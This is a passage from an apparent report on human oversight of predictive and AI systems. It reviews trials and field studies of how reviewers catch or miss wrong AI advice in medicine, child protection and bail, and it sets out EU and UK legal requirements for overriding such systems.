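In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied the deterioration itself in a randomised trial. They recruited 48 participants in Germany, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

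The researchers set the advice by hand so that it got worse over four blocks of ten recordings. Half the recordings in each block were normal.

| Block | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Participants' accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81%, below the AI |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Above the AI, below unaided participants |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Above the AI, below unaided participants |
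| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58%, below unaided participants |

Participants saw a picture of the sound while they listened. In the last block, the picture came from a different recording, which gave them an extra clue that something was wrong.

Because all the advice in block 4 was wrong and there were only two possible answers, participants' accuracy there equals the share of the AI's errors they caught, 58%. Guessing would have scored 50%. In block 1, participants' accuracy was almost nine points below the AI's, so they wrongly overrode at least 9.5% of its correct advice. If they also caught 58% of its errors in that block, they wrongly overrode about 16% of its correct advice, and overriding would have left overall accuracy unchanged if the AI's error rate had been about 21%.

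That estimate fits the other blocks. When the AI's error rate was 40%, overrides made the final decisions more accurate than the AI's predictions. But participants would have done even better without any advice, since their unaided accuracy stayed roughly level throughout.

Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. This design, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think for themselves. The researchers expected these participants to resist bad advice better, but in block 4 they caught 52% of the errors in the advice, compared with 65% in the group that saw the advice first.

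The difference between the groups in that block is about 1.75 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold for significance in a simple comparison, although the overall pattern across blocks did differ significantly between the groups. The safer reading is that judging first didn't help. Participants who judged first had recorded a view of their own, and on balance they still gave up right answers for wrong ones, so the lack of such a view can't be the only reason people follow bad advice.

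Schlicker and colleagues suspect that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in the unaided answers had fallen by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. The researchers regard this explanation as exploratory.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline in the AI's reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed it. The experiment had no comparison group whose AI stayed reliable, so nobody knows how many participants would have reported a decline that hadn't happened.

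A system-level override needs only one person to report the problem. If each physician independently has a one-in-eight chance of noticing, as in the unprompted answers, the chance that at least one out of ten notices is about 74%. This is more encouraging than the catch rate, but it assumes that colleagues would believe the physician who spoke up, and the one-in-eight figure comes from a case in which the AI's advice had become entirely wrong.

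The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The trial also can't separate the effect of the mismatched pictures in block 4 from the effect of the wrong advice. Participants had no patient to observe and no vital signs to consult, and some of that information might have helped them override correctly.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

An earlier experiment found that people caught a much smaller share of errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up.

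According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers chose the right grade 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

These figures convert directly into catch and false-override rates, and the last two columns follow from the condition for a net gain.

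| Readers | Catch rate | False-override rate | Accuracy if 30% of suggestions are wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 62% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 64% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 46% | 18% | 71% | 28% |

Following every suggestion would have given 70% accuracy. Only the very experienced readers did better, and only slightly. More experienced readers caught many more of the wrong suggestions, but they overrode correct ones about as often as less experienced readers did.

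The table may understate how often readers rejected wrong suggestions. BI-RADS has several grades, and a reader who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong grade counts as having missed the error. A disagreement of one grade may also make no difference to the patient's care. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read, some of the fall in accuracy would have happened without any suggestion.

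A pilot study from the same year, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, reports similar figures for 2,760 decisions about individual breasts. The radiologists were right in 78% of the cases the AI got right and 28% of the cases it got wrong. Overall, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

This study also provides something close to the record that Meehl wanted clinicians to keep. When radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right 30% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that the disagreements did harm, because there were several grades to choose from and the AI may also have been wrong in some of the other 70%. But the overall scores show that these radiologists would have done better to follow the AI.

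Other work has found higher catch rates. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* cites work by Alberdi and colleagues from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect mammography advice in 33% to 48% of cases, which implies catch rates of 52% to 67%. The readers, the images and the kind of advice all differed, so these higher rates don't show that radiologists have since become more likely to accept incorrect advice.

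A wrong suggestion can also affect where a radiologist looks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report, describes an experiment in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. They looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that some of these errors came before the readers weighed the AI's opinion against their own, in which case a right to override it would be of little use.

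### Advice from language models

A language model can produce an explanation with its answer, which may help a doctor check the reasoning or may make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the second possibility plausible but says that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that earlier work focused on whether the models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how their explanations influence physicians.

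In the clearest trial results, doctors didn't use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who had a language model scored 76% on diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group.

The trial shows that doctors and the model together lost most of the model's advantage, but it does not show how much of the loss came from doctors rejecting correct diagnoses they had seen. A doctor who asks the model a narrow question may never see the answer it would have given to the whole case, so the false-override rate may not be as high as it looks.

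*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) found no significant difference in success between physicians with an AI copilot and the AI working alone. However, the estimate was so imprecise that the physicians' odds of success could plausibly have been less than half the AI's or more than three times as high.

Neither result shows how often people catch wrong advice, because measuring that requires cases in which the researchers know the advice was wrong. Schlicker and colleagues doubt that physicians reliably correct wrong advice, based on their own trial and two 2025 studies of erroneous AI support, one by Biro and colleagues on messages to patients and one by Ryan and colleagues on mental-health treatment. The extent of the problem with language models is still uncertain, and the mammography rates can't safely be used to estimate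 it.

### Frequent errors in the laboratory and rare ones in practice

Experimenters make AI errors common because they would otherwise see hardly any. The heart-sound trial produced 1,920 final classifications. If the AI had been wrong in 0.1% of cases, the trial would have contained about two errors, and most participants would have seen none. Instead, the AI's advice was wrong in half of the trial's cases. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, used a lower error rate for chest X-rays, but 12 of the 90 results were still wrong.

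The cases are often unusual too. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how a high cancer rate affects radiologists' reading by giving them equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer. In ordinary screening, well under one woman in a hundred has cancer.

Frequent errors in laboratory experiments give people more reason to be suspicious, so participants may catch errors more often than workers would catch the first failure after years of good service. Ten correct mammogram suggestions only weakly reproduce that experience. Real work also adds fatigue and time pressure.

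Other differences favour the clinic. A doctor can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and has a stronger reason to take care, because a mistake could hurt someone. These advantages may not help much when an error is visible only in the image or recording the AI used, and the laboratory rate is probably too high for such errors, but it could be far too low for errors that a glance at the patient would reveal.

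False overrides matter even more when failures are rare. Suppose a predictor errs in 0.1% of cases and reviewers catch 58% of the errors, as they did in the last block of the heart-sound trial. The reviewers improve accuracy only if they wrongly override fewer than about one in 1,700 correct outputs. Where the data allow an estimate, the experiments above found rates of roughly one in ten to one in five. Those rates would be lower with easier cases, but they would have to fall by a factor of roughly 170 to 340 to reach that threshold.

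This conclusion can change when some mistakes do more harm than others. If an uncorrected error does 100 times as much harm as a wrong override, the same reviewers can wrongly override up to 5.8% of correct outputs and still do more good than harm. Whether people should guard against rare failures therefore depends heavily on how much harm those failures do, which the accuracy scores in these experiments don't measure.

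The experiments also mostly tested overrides in which the right answer was in the heart sound or mammogram that the AI had supposedly analysed too. A person who notices a missing foot that the form doesn't record has information the prediction left out, and the rate at which people catch errors on mammograms is weak evidence of how often they would act on such information. An experimenter could plant a fact like this in a simulated interview, though participants might then treat anything unusual as a clue. A more natural test arose when a technical fault produced wrong scores at a child-protection hotline, where the staff had information about the families that the score left out.

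## Override designs that the law requires or trials have tested

The low catch rates in the laboratory may be partly due to how experimenters set up the task, such as whether people saw the prediction before forming a view. Designers of real systems make the same choices, and lawmakers have started to require some of them. A good design helps people catch more errors without overriding more correct outputs or taking much more time. At a million decisions a year, each minute added per decision requires about ten more full-time reviewers.

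### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's credit. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

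1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
2. stay aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Reversing an output is a case-level override, and pressing the stop button is a system-level one. A safe state is easy to define for a machine that can stand still, but harder for an aircraft in flight or a care programme with thousands of clients.

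Awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely on software too much, has the weakest support of the abilities that concern knowledge. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output, so people can know about the bias and still show it.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or review time. A provider could supply training material, a guide to the scores and an override button, and the reviewers might still catch only a fifth of the errors, as the inexperienced mammogram readers did. The word "effectively" gives regulators grounds to object, but they would need a way to measure effectiveness. Technical standards might provide one, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay as one reason for postponing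 the rules.

That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit assessment, 16 months later than planned, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the applicable date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore run an old credit model unchanged for years without meeting Article 14. In civil aviation, regulators need only take the requirements into account when they write later rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

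Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker independently rejects 60% of false matches and 5% of true ones, two checkers stop 84% of false matches but also block nearly 10% of true ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, two checkers do better than the software alone only when more than 10.4% of matches are false, compared with 7.7% for one checker.

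Face recognition can easily exceed that level. Green reports that Detroit's police chief estimated that his department's system was wrong 96% of the time, and that officers in London judged matches correct three times as often as they were. A second check is probably worthwhile there, although two people looking at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake. At the earlier rate, it adds five minutes to each match that the first checker confirms. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest.

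### The British test of meaningful involvement

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a significant decision about a person counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law doesn't prescribe what an overseer must be able to do. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone), and ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as having meaningful involvement. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these provisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

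The Act leaves "meaningful" undefined, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, a token gesture doesn't count, and the reviewer must look at the decision while it can still change, have the power to change it, know the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. The Act sets a lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions don't count as entirely automated if a person merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Someone who approves cases without reading them would probably pass that test but fail the general one.

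Failing the general test doesn't make a decision unlawful. Outside sensitive data such as health records, an organisation can usually automate fully if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. It can therefore review every case or only those that people bring to it. In the earlier example, handling only appeals took about a quarter of the staff. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists helping businesses scale among the main benefits of automated decisions.

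Organisations also have a reason to claim meaningful human involvement when there is none, because the claim frees them from the safeguards. In a draft impact assessment of May 2026, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. EU data protection law still restricts decisions "based solely" on automated processing. The EU's top court interpreted that phrase in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, which the section on credit covers.

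### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of cognitive forcing with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. In one design, people decided first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they asked for it.

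People accepted a smaller share of wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation, though they still accepted some. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a design that helps on average may barely help some reviewers. In the heart-sound trial described earlier, deciding first did not help, so the effect isn't dependable across tasks.

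Having reviewers decide before they see the prediction also takes a lot of time. If an unaided judgement takes five minutes and checking a prediction takes two, the design adds three minutes to each case, or about 31 reviewers for a million decisions, which cancels the time the prediction was supposed to save. A 30-second wait adds about five reviewers for the same number of decisions. Showing predictions only on request adds almost no time, but people who never ask lose the benefit of a good predictor.

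An institution could lose less speed and scale by using these designs only on deferred cases, but they would then not help with errors that the predictor makes with confidence. A person also cannot decide before seeing the prediction when it arrives as an unrequested alarm, such as a sepsis alert.

### Explanations

Green cites several studies in which explaining a system's answers to people did not help them find its mistakes or make better use of its predictions. Some explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and some raised trust even when they had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

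The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes one of these experiments in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In the experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases, some with a recommendation from software. Their accuracy fell significantly when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues with more favourable results, in which people valued explanations most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and money was at stake.

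These findings are compatible if an explanation's value depends on how easily it lets someone check the answer. A list of plausible reasons takes effort to verify, so people may read it as reassurance. An explanation that shows which facts the formula used can reveal a missing one, such as diabetes in the Arkansas formula, but only to a reader who knows what should be there. Reading explanations for a million decisions at half a minute each takes about five reviewers, and checking them properly takes much longer.

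### Reasons and approval

Some institutions deliberately make automated predictions harder to override. The agency that runs the child-protection score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for certain overrides. Green lists both measures as worth evaluating rather than as proven, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning.

Written reasons for overrides could produce the record of disagreements that Meehl wanted, and would help staff notice when several overrides share a cause. If people override 6% of outputs and each note takes three minutes, a million decisions need about two more reviewers. The notes add an average of only 11 seconds per case, but only people who override have to write them. This makes agreeing easier, which could lower the catch rate. Asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances as well would reduce the imbalance.

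Supervisors, unlike notes, can stop bad overrides. Take the reviewers from the earlier theory section, who catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 5% of correct outputs. Suppose a supervisor approves 80% of their good overrides and 40% of their bad ones. For 10,000 cases, the results are:

| | Predictor wrong in 5% of cases | Predictor wrong in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides sent for approval | 775 | 2,150 |
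| Errors fixed after approval | 240 | 1,440 |
| Errors created after approval | 190 | 140 |
| Accuracy with no overrides | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy with free overrides | 93.25% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy with approval | 95.5% | 83% |

In normal conditions, requiring supervisors to approve overrides turns a harmful override policy into a slightly useful one. After a distribution shift, the requirement blocks more good overrides than bad ones and lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. If each approval takes five minutes, the average delay per case is 23 seconds in normal conditions and 65 seconds after the shift. The supervisors' workload therefore nearly triples when a backlog would do the most harm. An institution that requires approval should be ready to suspend it when overrides surge, after checking that the predictor is at fault.

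### Small adjustments

People who have seen a predictor make mistakes may refuse to use it, even when it predicts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether letting people make limited changes to a predictor's output would make them willing to use it. Participants could earn money by estimating how high-school students had ranked in a standardised maths test. After learning that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, they chose between its forecasts and their own.

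About a third of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About three-quarters chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or when they could freely change 10 of the 20 forecasts. In a second study, the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. Around 70% chose the model whether the limit was 10, five or two percentiles, compared with just under half of those who could not change the forecasts.

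People who could adjust the model also forecast more accurately, because more of them used it. This doesn't show that their adjustments were good. The result is useful to an institution whose staff can ignore a predictor, since letting them adjust it slightly may persuade them to use it. It doesn't justify letting people adjust a system that already decides by itself.

Limiting how far a reviewer can adjust a prediction adds no review time, but it caps the benefit of a good adjustment as well as the harm of a bad one. If a formula allots someone 32 hours of care and the assessor can see that the person needs 40, a two-hour limit leaves them six hours short. The limit suits reviewers who only reread the data the model used, because their large corrections are suspect. Reviewers who know a decisive fact missing from that data need an exception, perhaps with a supervisor's approval for larger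 changes.

### An alert that doctors could hardly override

In a randomised trial at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that left almost no room for discretion (*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, 2010). The alert was designed to stop clinicians from ordering warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can make warfarin strong enough to cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers divided 1,981 clinicians into a group that received the alert when they ordered both drugs and a control group that did not.

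Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts in the group with the stop, compared with 14% of the 148 alerts in the control group. But four patients got a drug late that they needed immediately (the antibiotic for two, warfarin for the other two), and the researchers ended the trial early.

If the first group had responded like the control group, clinicians would have reordered the drug after about 85 more of the alerts. That is roughly one delayed treatment for every 21 orders the stop prevented. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many of those 21 orders would have led to bleeding, but the trial's main measure was orders, not injuries. The number could be small, because doctors can sometimes give both drugs safely if they monitor the patient's blood.

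Like the hard limits on Airbus aircraft, the stop works poorly when the person has information the system lacks. Clinicians who accept the alert lose almost no time, but those with a good reason to proceed may lose hours. An average time per case would therefore hide the delays that ended the trial.

### Planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons and bombs into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. Screeners learn at once whether they caught the threat. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the idea for other kinds of oversight, because people stop paying attention when real failures are rare.

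If a predictor errs in 0.1% of cases and a manager plants errors in another 1%, reviewers see errors about eleven times as often. The manager can also measure the catch rate without waiting for outcomes that may arrive late or never. With 400 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 60% is accurate to within about five percentage points. To estimate the false-override rate, the manager also needs cases where the prediction is known to be right.

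Adding one planted case for every hundred real ones takes an average of only three extra seconds per real case, or about half a year of one reviewer's work per million decisions. Someone must also write convincing cases and remove them before they affect anyone.

Planted errors measure only how well reviewers catch failures that the designers can imagine, so a reviewer may do well on them and still miss an unforeseen failure. A manager can partly address this by asking people outside the design team to invent the cases, and by including some whose decisive fact appears only in an interview or a home visit.

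### Whether oversight rules give false assurance

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. He found the documents by searching recent laws, academic papers and news, so the counts apply to his collection and not to policy worldwide.

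He argues that none of the three approaches works. Restricting solely automated decisions encourages organizations to add a token human. Giving people discretion fails because they generally override at the wrong times, and the documents that asked for meaningful human input did not define it. The UK's 2025 Act combines the first and third approaches, and has so far left the regulator and ministers to define meaningful input.

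Frequent agreement with a system is a poor test of whether people are really checking its output, although some guidance treats it as a sign that they aren't. A perfect reviewer of a system that is right 99% of the time would agree with it 99% of the time. The EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed it in 95% of cases. Either blind trust or accurate predictions could explain that rate.

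Green's more serious criticism is that oversight rules do harm by making bad systems seem acceptable. An agency that would reject a predictor with a 5% error rate might accept it if it believes that reviewers will catch 60% of the errors and so lower the rate to 2%. With the reviewers' false overrides included, the error rate is 6.75%, as in the table on supervisors' approval, which is higher than the predictor's rate without review.

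Green's example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that the score can't improve sentences if it isn't allowed to change them.

The EDPS reached similar conclusions in 2025. It listed twelve assumptions that it considers mistaken or unsafe:

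| Subject | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| The system | It will meet only the conditions its designers expected; it will hand unusual cases to a person |
| People and system together | Automation doesn't influence human judgement; a supervised decision isn't automated; operators have the authority to decide; people and machines do better together; operators have adequate means to override; explanations improve oversight; oversight makes up for a system's defects |
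| The operator | Knows what to do; is able to do it; has the right intentions |

The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a failure. Its example for the assumption about authority is the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, applied to school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisers had no power to change how it used the algorithm. These examples show that the assumptions can fail, but not how often they do, because the EDPS chose them to illustrate failure and had no reason to include institutions where oversight worked.

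### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, add that blaming the operator can keep a faulty system in use.

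In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man because of a false face match. According to Green, the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said that face recognition hadn't failed. The investigators had done poor work, but the chief and the companies had chosen to use a system that the chief himself described as almost always wrong.

Fear of blame can also discourage justified overrides. Operators can blame the software if they accept a wrong output but only themselves if they override a correct one, which gives them a reason to accept outputs they doubt. The EDPS says that some operators hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right.

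Operators may also put their employer's interests first. The EDPS describes a 2025 study in which the European Commission's research centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to favour the company's interests over fairness. The override button that Article 14 requires would not have changed these priorities.

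Chiodo and colleagues see a conflict between assigning responsibility clearly and keeping a person informed. If a person can only stop a system, it is clear who did what, but the person sees little of how the system reached its answer. If the person and the system exchange questions and answers throughout, as a driver and a route planner might when working out a journey, the person understands and can correct more, but it is harder to say whose decision it was. Each exchange also takes time, which limits this kind of oversight to decisions that justify a long review. The argument is theoretical and treats the human as a fixed source of answers, so readers can't tell from it how much people's decisions would improve.

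### What effective oversight would need

Supporters of oversight can reply that most of these failures happen because organisations spend too little on it. The EDPS still recommends oversight, provided that organisations give reviewers enough time, train them on real examples of the system's failures, don't punish them for overriding it and bring in outside auditors. It cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. A two-hour training session for each of the 52 reviewers needed for a million decisions adds less than half a second of reviewer time per decision.

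Green accepts that better design could help, but says how much is an open question. He doubts that it could solve the problem, because judging a prediction is often harder than making one. He would instead require an agency to publish evidence that its algorithm and its form of oversight work, and to get public approval before using them. This position is close to the reply. The main difference is that Green would keep the algorithm out of use while the evidence is missing.

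He is right about reviewers who have only the information the algorithm uses. When an algorithm leaves out something important, he would add it or stop using the algorithm. Adding it works if the omission recurs, but not for rare facts like Meehl's broken leg. Every formula omits some rare facts, so abandoning formulas for that reason would mean abandoning all of them, including those that outperform people. Institutions that keep their formulas therefore still need people who can override them.

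Testing reviewers before a system goes live takes little time compared with the reviewing itself. At five minutes each, reviewing 400 wrong outputs and 400 correct ones takes about 67 hours, less than 0.1% of the 83,333 hours needed to review a million decisions. For reviewers who visit people at home, the same test at two hours per case takes 1,600 hours, or one person's working year.

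## Field studies in child protection, bail, benefits and retail

### Wrong risk scores at a child-protection hotline

When someone phones the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether a social worker should investigate the family. In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a risk score for most calls. A technical fault, discovered later, made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analyses the workers' decisions to study how trained staff treat wrong predictions about real children, a situation researchers could not ethically arrange.

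Two statistical models produce the score. For each child, one estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home, and the other the chance of another call to the hotline. The software converts both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20 and displays the highest figure for any child in the case. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, it also displays the label "mandatory screen-in". A worker then needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

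The database queries that fetched the families' records during the call wrongly returned zero for some items. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to correct, but some were too low and others too high. Zero is an ordinary value for many of these items, so a detector of unfamiliar data might well have missed the errors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the displayed ones. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, such as reports of sexual abuse, and calls about families already under investigation. In the remaining 11,802 cases, the worker had a real choice. If workers had simply followed the display, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was.

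| On display | Correct score | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | All calls with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |

Workers coped well with scores that were too low. If a call should have had the mandatory label, they investigated it at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The findings from social workers' visits suggest these were good decisions. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others.

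The evidence that workers corrected scores that were too high is weaker. They overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, so they were only somewhat more likely to override a label when it was wrong. The need for approval may have discouraged them from closing some calls. That can't be the whole explanation, because there was even less sign that they corrected overestimates among calls with lower scores, where they needed no approval.

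These percentages aren't strictly catch rates, because the score is only one reason to investigate and a mislabeled call may still have warranted a visit.

Workers had information that the faulty score lacked, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which included the correct values of the items the software had read as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start with the score would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the generation that follows the last manual operators.

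The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. Before the county introduced the tool, they had investigated 58% of the calls that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They may just have kept giving some weight to their own reading of the case. That would still protect children, but it wouldn't reveal the fault. The tool displayed none of the data behind the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the problem if it had. The workers' many overrides of individual scores therefore didn't lead anyone to correct the tool itself, which would have fixed every later score.

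The recalculation may also explain part of the workers' apparent success. Some records change after a call, for example when the authorities identify a different person as the abuser. If investigations led to such changes, investigated calls would tend to have higher recalculated scores, and workers would appear to have spotted more underestimates than they did. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

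The tool seems to have helped despite its fault. Workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but the share of investigations that led the county to open a new case rose from 18% to 21%. Since a person had to answer every call anyway, letting that person make the final decision probably added little time.

### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

The hotline study mostly measures workers' decisions against a corrected score. Measuring them against what happened to the children is harder, because when workers closed a call, nobody visited the family. This problem, called selective labels, is especially severe in bail decisions. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a new crime before trial if released.

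In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023, published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so researchers could evaluate their decisions by that standard alone.

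Without a way to fill in the missing outcomes, the data show almost nothing about the judges' skill. If every detained defendant would have behaved well, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be as different from the share under the opposite assumption as 0% is from 98%. Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range in four steps:

1. The court's rota assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so different judges saw similar people.
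2. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, which left few outcomes missing. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone.
3. They repeated this for a range of risk scores, which gave the misconduct rate that the algorithm would produce at each release rate.
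4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge didn't look unskilled just for releasing more people.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

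Judges seem to have detained the wrong people. Among the 83% of defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If they had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so. Taken at face value, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct.

This comparison with random choice is uncertain. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the true figure could be as high as the 15.9% among those released. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points. The comparison with the algorithm is more certain. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result also held for each type of misconduct separately and when the researchers weighted offences by harm.

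Deciding these cases took the judges little time. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, so the roughly 11,000 cases a year took at most about 920 hours, plus the time to read each file. The researchers estimated that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would have prevented about 300 misconduct offences a year.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues also compared the judges who were likely to do worse than the algorithm with the rest. The two groups overrode it about equally often, and the defendants in those cases looked similar in the data it used. Years of experience, sex, race and political party didn't predict which group a judge was in, but judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

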